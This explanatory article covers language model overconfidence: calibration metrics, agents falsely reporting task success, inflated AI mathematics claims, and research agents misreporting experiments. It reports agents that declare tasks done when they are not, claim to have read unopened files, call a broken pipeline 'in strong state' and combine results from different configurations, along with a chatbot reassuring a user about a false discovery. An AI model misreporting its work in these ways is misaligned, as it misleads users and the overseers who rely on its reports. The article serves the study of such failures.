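# Overconfidence of language models in their own reasoning and work

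## What overconfidence means for a language model and how it is measured

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a small unit of text) at a time. An agent is a language model that works through many steps with tools such as a file system, a terminal or a browser. Both often express more certainty in an answer, a proof or a finished job than the result warrants, which researchers call overconfidence. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, describe an example from a benchmark of telecom support tasks. An agent had to raise a connection's speed to at least 200 Mbps. It called a function named "done" when the measured speed was 27.5 Mbps, and the surrounding software, which treats that call as the signal to stop, ended the run.

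Many systems depend on signals of this kind. Wang and colleagues looked at 17 widely used frameworks for building agents, and in 13 of them output from the model itself decides when work stops. (They picked the frameworks for coverage, so the count is no estimate for the whole industry.)

### An answer, a task, a report

A language model can be overconfident about at least three things. The first is an answer, such as the name of a capital city or the final number of a calculation. The second is its chance of completing a task, such as fixing a bug through a series of file edits and test runs. The third is its work report, the account an agent gives its user of what it did and what the results were.

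Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, distinguish two probabilities, one for answering questions and one for completing tasks. P(IK), the "probability that I know", comes from Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and applies to questions a model can answer from what it has learned. P(IS), the "probability that I succeed", is the probability that an agent built on a particular model succeeds at a task, given the information available at the time of asking. That information may be only the task description, a half-finished attempt or a complete proposed fix, so one task can yield several estimates, which may differ.

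A work report describes what an agent has already done, so it involves no forecast. When an agent reports that it ran the tests, its transcript (the full record of its messages, tool calls and tool results) usually shows whether it did.

An agent can succeed at a task while misreporting its progress. Wang and colleagues required customer-service agents to end every message with a tag for the current stage of the task, and compared the tags with the state of the simulated system. One run with GPT-5.5 succeeded although both of its mid-task tags were for a stage the agent had already left. In other runs, the agent tagged the task as complete while work remained. For the five systems with the least accurate mid-task tags, most errors understated progress. Between 82% and 90% of their wrong but well-formed mid-task tags were for an earlier stage, and the remaining 10–18% marked the task as complete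 too soon.

### Reading confidence off a model

At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and researchers can treat these probabilities as a measure of confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. The product shrinks as the response gets longer, so ten tokens at 95% each give about 60%. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) takes the geometric mean instead, which would stay at 95% for a response of any length. Both methods measure how likely the model is to produce that exact wording, but the same true statement can be worded in many ways. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) lists another limitation, which is that outsiders may not have access to a commercial model's token probabilities.

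A more direct method is to ask the model for a probability. The prompt that Kim and Kang use requests a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. This works on any model that can follow the instruction. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that most of the stated probabilities fell between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five, and suggested that the models may have been imitating the way people talk about confidence. Small models still tend to report high confidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

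Researchers can also ask a model the same question repeatedly and count how often the answers match, on the assumption that a confident model should answer consistently. If eight of ten answers agree, they put its confidence at 80%. But a model with a firm misconception will give the same wrong answer ten times and score 100%. Repetition also multiplies the computation needed, which is tolerable for a short question but much less so for an agent task that runs for hours.

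Models rarely state a numerical confidence when they report on their work, so their confidence has to be judged from their wording. Some markers of confidence are explicit, such as "I'm not sure". The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also lists implicit ones, such as the amount of detail or a mention of someone's expertise. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) used phrase searches to classify the closing messages from runs in which a customer-service agent had failed. It labelled messages with phrases like "successfully" and "all set" as claiming success, those with phrases like "I cannot" and "unable" as acknowledging failure, and those that matched both lists or neither as ambiguous. Human readers agreed with the labels on 91.5% of 200 messages from the two clear groups. The method is coarse, because it would probably give "successfully updated,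 I think" the same label as "successfully updated".

These readings can differ for the same answer. Kim and Kang kept each model's answer and stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when measuring token probabilities. Across five open models and four sets of questions, mean token confidence in the same answers was 15% after a bare question and 73% after the prompt that had originally produced them. The models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set after the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 after the original prompt. In 8 of the 20, changing the prompt changed whether stated or token confidence was better calibrated. A figure such as "90% confident" therefore means little without knowing how the confidence was measured.

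Some studies appear to disagree because they measure different properties of a model's confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that models tuned on human feedback can be better calibrated in the percentages they state than in their token probabilities. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* favours token probabilities, because their spread separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than the stated percentage does. Both can be true of one model, since a well-calibrated measure can still be poor at separating right answers from wrong ones.

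### Calibration, discrimination and a worked example

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures, regardless of average confidence. Overconfidence is the amount by which a model's average stated confidence exceeds its actual success rate.

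Suppose a model estimates its chance of success on 100 tasks. It gives 90% for 60 of them and 60% for the other 40, and it succeeds on half of each group. Its mean confidence is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%. Its success rate is 50%, so its overconfidence is 28 percentage points.

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts claims into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps by group size:

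ECE = Σ (group size ÷ total) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

In the example, this gives 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.28. ECE equals overconfidence here only because confidence exceeds accuracy in both groups. With real data, researchers have to choose the groups, and Kim and Kang use ten bins of equal width by default. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so Ma and colleagues add a variant, positive calibration error, that counts only the groups whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. They also warn that ECE can fall during training simply because accuracy has risen.

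The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. The 90% group scores 0.41 (half its tasks contribute 0.01 and half contribute 0.81), the 60% group scores 0.26, and the weighted average is 0.35. If a task has a true chance p of success and the model states q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero when q equals p, so the model minimizes its expected score by stating the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule, and the methods that train models to state calibrated confidence build on such rules.

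AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen success got higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. In the example, successes and failures have the same mix of 90% and 60% ratings, so AUROC is 0.5.

Two other imaginary models, on 100 tasks of which 50 succeed, show how far the measures can diverge.

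| Confidence given | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 60 tasks, 60% to 40, half of each succeed | 28 points | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| 50% to every task | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 95% to every success, 85% to every failure | 40 points | 0.45 | 0.36 | 1.0 |

A model that succeeds on half its tasks and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which tasks to check. If it instead reported 95% for every success and 85% for every failure, it would be badly overconfident, yet a user who learned to distrust anything below 90% would catch every failure. A fixed correction can lower inflated confidence to the right level, but no correction can separate successes from failures when the model reports the same confidence for both.

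For a report that just reads "done", researchers count how often a model claims success on a task it failed, since none of these measures applies directly. The resulting rate depends heavily on the denominator. Advani found 616 false claims of success, which were 36% of the 1,730 failed runs but only about 6% of all 9,876 runs.

### Overclaims and their neighbours

A model overclaims when it says it did or achieved something and its own records contradict this. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) use essentially this definition in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, and give the example of an agent that claims to have read a file it never opened. Checking for an overclaim requires comparing the agent's report with the transcript, but not judging the agent's intent or the quality of its work. Even if a code review catches every bug, the agent has overclaimed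 if it says it reviewed files it never opened. Failing to mention skipped files is not an overclaim, and Smyth and colleagues count it separately as an omission.

Hallucination is the concept closest to overclaiming. The term usually means output that conflicts with the input or with facts about the world, such as a citation to a book that does not exist. A checker identifies a hallucination by comparing the output with a source text or a reference work. An overclaim is about the agent's own actions, and the model already has the evidence against it. However, Advani suggests that a false claim of success can count as a hallucination about task completion, while Smyth and colleagues treat the two as separate.

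To lie, in the ordinary sense, a speaker must believe that a statement is false and intend to mislead. This is hard to establish for a language model. Honesty benchmarks, as Smyth and colleagues describe them, try to do so by first eliciting a belief and then pressuring the model to contradict it. Some overclaims may well be lies, but a transcript showing that the model never opened a file does not show what the model represented internally when it wrote the report.

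Sycophancy is agreeing with a view the user has expressed, such as praising a weak business plan because its author seems proud of it. Agents overclaim even in response to neutral requests, which contain no view to agree with.

Comparing a report with the agent's own records, rather than with the actual outcome, also separates overclaims from other false reports. Advani compares an agent's closing message with the final state of a database and calls a mismatch a false success. In his example, an airline agent announces a $686 refund, but the database has no record of it. If the refund tool had returned an error, the message would also be an overclaim. If the tool had returned a confirmation and the airline's system had then lost the refund, the message would be a false success but not an overclaim, because the agent could not have known. Similarly, the "done" at 27.5 Mbps was an overclaim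 if the agent's records contained both the speed reading and the 200 Mbps requirement, and a misjudgment if they did not.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, use the developer's reaction as another measure. They studied logs of real coding sessions and recorded a misreport only when the developer objected, for example by replying that a supposedly working feature still failed. This method finds errors that mattered to someone but misses false reports that nobody noticed.

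A model can overclaim without giving probability estimates that are too high. For example, an agent might write "all tests pass" without running them, even though it would estimate its chance of success at 40% if asked. More accurate estimates would not necessarily prevent this, so measurements of a model's stated confidence and of the accuracy of its reports are separate evidence.

### The stages of training

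In the pretraining stage, a language model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. It picks up facts and skills this way, and also how people write, including the phrases they use to express certainty. Work summarised in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* suggests that models partly copy the language of confidence from their training text, so some of the confidence a model expresses may be only imitation.

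Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. Typically, people compare responses to the same request, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses tasks whose results a program can check, for example by comparing a final number or running a test suite. In a common algorithm, GRPO, the model produces a group of responses to one prompt, the program scores each, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Ma and colleagues give a response's advantage as its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight responses are right, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the mean is 0.25, each right response gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about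 −0.6. The response's stated confidence is not part of the calculation, and Ma and colleagues found that token confidence rose during such training.

RLHF and RLVR both depend on a grader, the person, program or model that scores an output. A grader can reward only apparent success, meaning what looks like success to the grader or user. For a sum with a known answer, apparent and actual success are practically the same. But Smyth and colleagues point out that training on long agent tasks often assigns a single score to the entire run, so a false sentence in the final report can receive the same reward as the true sentences around it.

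## Claims to have solved hard problems in mathematics

Specialists who read a mathematical proof carefully usually come to agree on whether it is complete, so mathematics is a good field for comparing what language models claim with what they have done. But careful reading is slow, and a false claim can spread widely before anyone finishes checking the proof. Between 2025 and late 2026, models, the companies that build them and users all made such claims. The models' real ability rose quickly over the same period, and some of the boldest claims have so far held up.

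### Olympiad proofs in 2025

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested language models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release, before solutions could enter the training data. Each problem requires a full proof and is worth up to seven points. Every model attempted each problem four times. The four judges had all been on a national olympiad team or in the final selection for one. Two judges graded each problem independently, and in the first edition they didn't know which model had written which solution.

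The six models in that edition averaged between 0.9 and 2.0 points out of 42, or under 5%. None of their 144 attempts earned full marks. Petrov and colleagues point out that human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, whereas the models "almost always claimed to have solved the problems". In two notable exceptions, o3, an OpenAI model added later, wrote that it couldn't produce a rigorous solution to problem 2. If only full marks count as a solution, the first six models were wrong every time they claimed to have solved a problem.

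The judges also recorded where each proof first went wrong. Flawed logic was the most common fault. The model o3-mini often called an essential step "trivial" and skipped it, and several models checked a pattern on small numbers and then asserted that it held for all numbers. QwQ correctly found that the answer to problem 5 was all even numbers, but boxed only the number 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute the boxed answers to training that rewards a clearly marked final answer, which most of these problems don't require.

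Asking another model to check the proof would not have helped much at the time. Petrov and colleagues gave three models the grading scheme and a correct solution, and had them mark solutions that human judges had already marked. o3-mini gave its own solutions 19.5 points out of 42, while the human judges had given them 0.9. o4-mini's marks were closer to the human marks overall, but it favoured answers from OpenAI's models.

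Models have since scored higher, and the best one in the later edition reached 12.6 points, or 30%. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a different and equally demanding contest, by solving five of the six problems. Former medalists graded the answers anonymously, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), though nobody outside the company had confirmed the result at the time. A model that solves more problems makes fewer false claims even if it never admits failure, so higher scores alone don't show that models have become better at recognising a bad proof.

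### A persuaded user and false theorems

In August 2025 The New York Times reported on Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who became convinced, over about three weeks of conversation with ChatGPT, that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. He repeatedly asked the chatbot whether the idea was real, and it kept reassuring him. He stopped believing in the discovery after Google's Gemini answered that it was very unlikely to be genuine. Gemini's answer came without the weeks of encouraging messages that preceded ChatGPT's later answers.

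*BrokenMath* (2025) tests a smaller version of the same problem: whether a model will "prove" a false theorem because a user presents it as true. It uses theorems from advanced competitions held in 2025, so that models are less likely to have seen them. A language model altered each theorem into a plausible but demonstrably false version, and an expert checked the result. The model being tested is asked to prove the false version.

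Another model sorts each response into one of four categories. The worst is attempting to prove the false statement, and the best is disproving it and reconstructing the original theorem. The categories in between matter because a model can notice that something is wrong without giving the user a correct theorem. The test covers a single request, so it can't measure how a model's judgment holds up over weeks of conversation with a hopeful user. It also measures a different failure from the olympiad study, where models wrote flawed proofs of true statements.

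### Erdős problems that were only listed as open

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, many of them still unsolved. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists them on a website and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on eleven more.

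Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". In a reply quoted by Slashdot, he explained that "open" on his site means only that "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it." GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers that Bloom had missed. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the researchers deleted most of their posts and admitted the mistake. It also says that Sébastien Bubeck, another OpenAI researcher, knew what GPT-5 had contributed and still used the ambiguous phrase "found solutions".

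OpenAI's staff, not GPT-5, seem to have made the overclaim. They wrote the posts that the two outlets quote, and none of those posts quotes GPT-5 as claiming a new proof. The literature search was still useful. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, sees this kind of work as AI's most immediate use in mathematics.

Two months later, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price made a similar mistake. They had been giving Erdős problems to GPT-5.2, which made little progress when told that a problem was unsolved, so they worded their requests to make the problems seem easier. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for problem 333, and wrote that they believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely on its own. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled it in a 1977 paper.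 Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) recounts the episode and quotes Barreto as saying that he had "fallen for this twice now".

Barreto and Price next used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, about when certain numbers are divisible by others. They had a solution by 4 January 2026, and nobody could find an earlier proof. Barreto verified the logic with Aristotle, a tool made by the startup Harmonic. Price checked solutions by pasting each one into a fresh chatbot, asking it to find errors and repeating until the argument seemed sound. He says he can't verify the results himself, so he and Barreto look for mathematicians who can. Both are co-authors with Tao and others of a May 2026 paper that resolves problem 1196.

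Other users don't check the model's work themselves. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post papers of 100 to 200 pages in which a model wrote the proof, checked it and wrote the paper, and that "no human has read it". Readers have to check such a proof themselves to tell whether it resembles the work on problem 728 or the failed olympiad proofs.

### Ten unpublished problems

*First Proof* (2026) used ten unpublished results to keep people from mistaking a solution already in the literature for a new one. The problems arose in the research of working mathematicians, who had solved them but had not put the solutions online. They posted encrypted answers in advance, and people had a week in February 2026 to try the problems with AI.

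The organisers also ran models themselves. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two held up under expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. The problems were much harder than those in the olympiad study almost a year earlier, and the models were much stronger, but they still presented failed proofs as finished.

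OpenAI used an unreleased model to attempt all ten First Proof problems and published the results. It first said that six of the attempts were likely to be correct. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI withdrew its support for the attempt at problem 2 after commentary from the organisers and further analysis by mathematicians. It still said that at least five of the others had "a high chance of being correct", while several remained under review. That estimate draws on expert feedback but isn't an official score, because the organisers didn't grade the first batch.

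People had already done much of the filtering by then. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts commented, and for some problems chose the best of several attempts. One error among six endorsed proofs is much better than eight among ten, but it partly reflects the judgment of the people who chose what to endorse. James Lee, an OpenAI researcher, said that the company was training the model for more rigour, so that it could think for hours and "remain highly confident in its conclusions", though greater confidence is an improvement only if the conclusions are also right more often.

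The organisers ran a second batch as a formal benchmark. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes how they graded ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems that academic teams had built around publicly available models. With this approach, the company no longer chooses what to vouch for, but the grading takes experts many hours of reading.

### What a formal proof checker settles

Lean, a programming language for mathematics, can replace much of that reading. An author writes the definitions, the statement to be proved and the proof in code. Lean then checks the proof and rejects any step that does not follow from the rules of logic, the definitions or results already proved. A model can propose thousands of flawed arguments, and Lean will reject them however confident they sound.

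A successful check establishes that the code proves the statement written in it, but someone still has to confirm that this statement, with all its definitions, expresses the intended problem. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If an author carelessly defined "prime" as "odd", Lean would accept a very short, valid proof of the wrong statement, because any even number n above 2 equals 1 + (n − 1), and both parts are odd.

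Lean also can't establish that a result is new. It would accept a formal version of Erdős's 1977 argument just as it would accept an original one. It can also accept a proof that no person understands.

Writing a proof in Lean can be a large project. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced, correctly, that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's "unit distance" conjecture of 1946, about distances between points in a plane. The written proof was 18 pages long. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the written proof could cite a deep theorem that nobody had yet put into Lean. People therefore checked the proof first, and OpenAI released it with comments by nine leading mathematicians on its correctness and importance. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it to a top journal "without any hesitation". Other mathematicians improved the result within weeks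 and soon used related techniques on other problems.

A single success doesn't show how often models succeed, especially when a company chooses which results to announce. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI presented ten further results, most of them with Lean files, from an early version of its model Astra. The programmer Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each result but had not disclosed how many problems it had spent that much on without solving them. To address this difficulty, *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests models on randomly sampled conjectures by human mathematicians.

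In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a set of 68 Erdős problems that Bloom judged significant and difficult. All were unsolved as of August 2026. A model has to produce a Lean proof or disproof, so it cannot raise its score by merely claiming a solution. It has $300 of computation and 72 hours per problem. Of the five models tested, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Every failed attempt ran out of budget without a verified proof.

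Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different setups, and reported them separately from the benchmark score.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 |

None of the 172 attempts on the remaining 63 problems succeeded. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. The solutions are real, and a specialist considered the problems hard, but repeated attempts solved only five of the 68. The Lean requirement may hide some successes, since a model could find a correct argument but run out of budget while formalizing it.

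The benchmark also depends on its problems being stated correctly. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already formalized 50 of the 68 problems, and Epoch AI used an AI system to formalize the other 18. It reviewed these itself, warned that errors might remain, and sought outside experts to check them again.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, is to determine whether the speed of an initially smooth flow can grow without limit in a finite time under these equations. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it can. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. They reached it about 88 hours after the first agents started,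 and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours on the Lean version.

The official problem comes in four versions. Proving A or B would show that flows stay smooth, and proving C or D would show that they can break down. OpenAI claimed to have proved C and D, in which a smooth external force acts on the fluid. Proving either would resolve the problem as the Clay Institute states it, but would leave open whether a flow can break down without such a force. OpenAI described the force in its announcement and said that it did not intend to claim the prize. Before awarding it, the institute would require publication in an approved outlet and at least two years of scrutiny, as TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* notes.

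OpenAI published the Lean code, so anyone can run the check. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean result gave mathematicians confidence in the claim from the first day. But the accompanying paper was 166 pages long, and Gregory Eyink, a mathematical physicist at Johns Hopkins University, said in Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the proof, "certainly not on the human side".

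On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks that the code contains a correct solution and that the paper describes something different, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI said that its models might have produced two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore probably still proved, but Lean has not checked the proof in the paper.

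### The 722 manuscripts

On the same day, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The model had worked through about 4,000 problems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reported that nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt, and that the average result took the equivalent of three hours of computation by ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts include claimed proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known conjecture in theoretical computer science, and of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds that the independent panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted on the release has not endorsed the findings.

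About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's collection of AI mathematics manuscripts have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that some results without a formal proof could contain errors. That description is fair for the collection as a whole, but it doesn't identify the faulty manuscripts.

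The first errors emerged within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others to repair proofs or correct statements. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae, drawing on Scientific American, credits outside experts.

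The three withdrawals suggest that at least 0.4% of the manuscripts had serious errors, but the true share could be higher because mathematicians had read few of the manuscripts closely. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn research, that he suspected there were more errors. He also thought OpenAI should have released the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the manuscripts that had not been checked in Lean, which were the majority.

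Reading the manuscripts has been slow. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through thirty in number theory, his own field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal verification. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved and couldn't understand the paper. The author also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the major results, and the model called it "a serious hallucination". A chatbot's verdict on a proof is weak evidence, whether it is a dismissal like this one or generous marks like o3-mini's. But the exchange does show that one OpenAI model can confidently dismiss what another confidently claims.

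If each of the 372 groups corresponded to one of the 4,000 problems attempted, the model would have produced a result worth publishing for about 9% of them. The groups probably don't correspond one-to-one with the problems, since a group can contain consequences and alternative proofs, and OpenAI chose which results were significant enough to release. Sutherland asked the company to also publish the problems its model had failed to solve.

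### Claims that few people can check

On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. This is the first half of another Millennium Prize Problem. The proof doesn't address the second half, which concerns the masses of the particles that the theory predicts. OpenAI at first withheld the 1,147-page written proof and asked five physicists to assess the result.

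On 10 November the physicists said they were satisfied, having checked that the statement in the roughly million-line Lean code matched the problem. Lean cannot check this itself, and if they got the statement right, the theorem is very probably true. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying of the written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it. They published the code but not the written proof, so other mathematicians could repeat the check but could not yet study the explanation.

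On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, wrote that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He supplied the proof as Lean code. He had chosen the approach, and Claude had supplied key steps that he did not yet fully understand. In a footnote, he warned that his summary of those steps "might make zero sense". James Maynard of the University of Oxford was 98 or 99% confident in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

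Reports differ on how thoroughly outsiders had checked the proof. That article says that nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming that the formal statement is the real Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says that specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified the proof. Both can be true if the specialists confirmed that the code passes but did not separately review the statement.

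On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper on the version of the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI's September result leaves open. They claim that a calm fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force. By late November, nobody outside the team had reported checking the proof, and the team had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

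## Research agents that report results they did not get

No tool can check experiments the way Lean checks mathematical proofs. Readers can compare an agent's report with its logs, but a project that lasts several days may involve hundreds of experiments, so many readers rely on the report alone.

### A pipeline "in strong state"

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) built research tasks from five machine learning papers that had received special recognition at major conferences in 2025. For each paper, they kept the data, the evaluation scripts and the baselines (existing methods used for comparison) but removed the paper's own method. An agent had to devise a method that beat the strongest baseline. The task description listed the baseline scores, and the agent could run the grading script at any time.

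An agent based on GPT-5 attempted each task three times, with limits of 12 hours and $10 in model costs. It beat the strongest baseline in one of the 15 attempts and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average.

One task involved reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, for example to make a simulated robot walk. A replay buffer stores past experience so that the program can learn from it repeatedly. The score is the average return, where return is the total reward per episode. The strongest baseline reached 3,395, and the original paper's method reached about 4,102.

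To test whether agents fail because they lack good ideas, Garikaparthi and colleagues did an extra run on this task in which they gave the agent a short description of the paper's idea. The idea was to train a generator that adds artificial experience to the buffer, favouring the most useful kinds. The agent described this correctly in its plan, but the logs show that its generator never produced any artificial experiences, with a count of zero at every checkpoint.

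The agent's messages stayed optimistic throughout. At message 5,245 it wrote that returns "should improve substantially", when they were near zero. About 950 messages later it predicted that results would improve as long jobs continued. At message 7,237 it described its pipeline as "in strong state", when the average return was about 17, or 0.5% of the baseline. The description was wrong even if it referred only to whether the code was working, because the buffer was empty. The run ended with an average return of 71.

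Garikaparthi and colleagues suggest that agents commit to a method early and then interpret each further step as confirmation. All three optimistic messages followed a code change or a job launch, before any result could support them. A basic check, such as comparing the pipeline with the baseline, would probably have exposed the fault, but the agent had not run one first. When results are poor, agents tend to blame the settings or the length of training, which gives them a reason to adjust something and launch again. They can keep using a broken method for many rounds because they don't treat any result as evidence against the method itself.

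Agents also explained away signs that a job had died. One agent, running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, started a training job that crashed. The job's log stopped growing at 12:57, and the agent checked it at least six times between 20:46 and 22:13. It wrote that the timestamp was stuck, but suggested that the system might be holding back the output and kept waiting.

The "strong state" message comes from a single run that included a hint. Garikaparthi and colleagues report seeing subtler forms of the same overconfidence in many of their more than 35 runs, but don't give a count.

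These were messages from the middle of a run, which an agent could still correct in its final report. In another case, the reported results themselves were misleading. An agent in Claude Code tested two configurations of a system that matches images with text. One found the right text for an image 79.0% of the time, but the right image for a text only 0.1% of the time. The other found the right image 79.26% of the time and the right text 0.1% of the time. The agent reported 79.0% and 79.26% as the results of one method, although no single configuration had achieved both. Garikaparthi and colleagues caught this when they verified the results, and discarded them.

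### Evaluators that trust the summary

This kind of optimism can spread when one agent treats another's summary as evidence. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried to produce four machine learning papers with as little human help as possible, and three of the four projects failed. Agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed ideas, planned experiments and evaluated the results, while Claude Code ran the experiments and wrote the papers.

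The models repeatedly reported success despite obvious failures. Trehan and Chopra traced this to the evaluation step, where the evaluating agent relied on report files from the experiment stage and didn't examine the raw logs. Those reports emphasized good signs and left out basic problems. The drafts contained further exaggerations. Claude Code would call a project "the first ever paper" in its field or claim "seminal contributions", regardless of the results.

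In one of the failed projects, the agent had to rebuild Dreamer, an established reinforcement learning method, as a baseline. It accidentally passed the program dummy rewards of zero instead of the real ones, so the part that learns from rewards had nothing to learn. The rebuilt baseline performed 95% below its established level, which made any comparison with it meaningless, but the agents made the comparison anyway.

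The evaluators were unreliable, but they didn't approve everything. The evaluating agent eventually caught this failure, rated the faithfulness of the implementation "Low" and called for a complete rebuild. In another project, Claude Code abandoned the planning method under study because training was too slow, and substituted a simpler one. The evaluating agent pointed out that the project's name no longer matched what the code did.

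The fourth project tested a way to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The method failed, and the agents turned the project into a study of why. In the first draft, they still played down faulty outputs and statistically insignificant results until a person stepped in. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted the finished paper as one of 48 from 254 valid submissions. But the reviewers saw a version that people had edited, partly to tone down its claims, so their approval is little evidence that the unedited draft was reliable.

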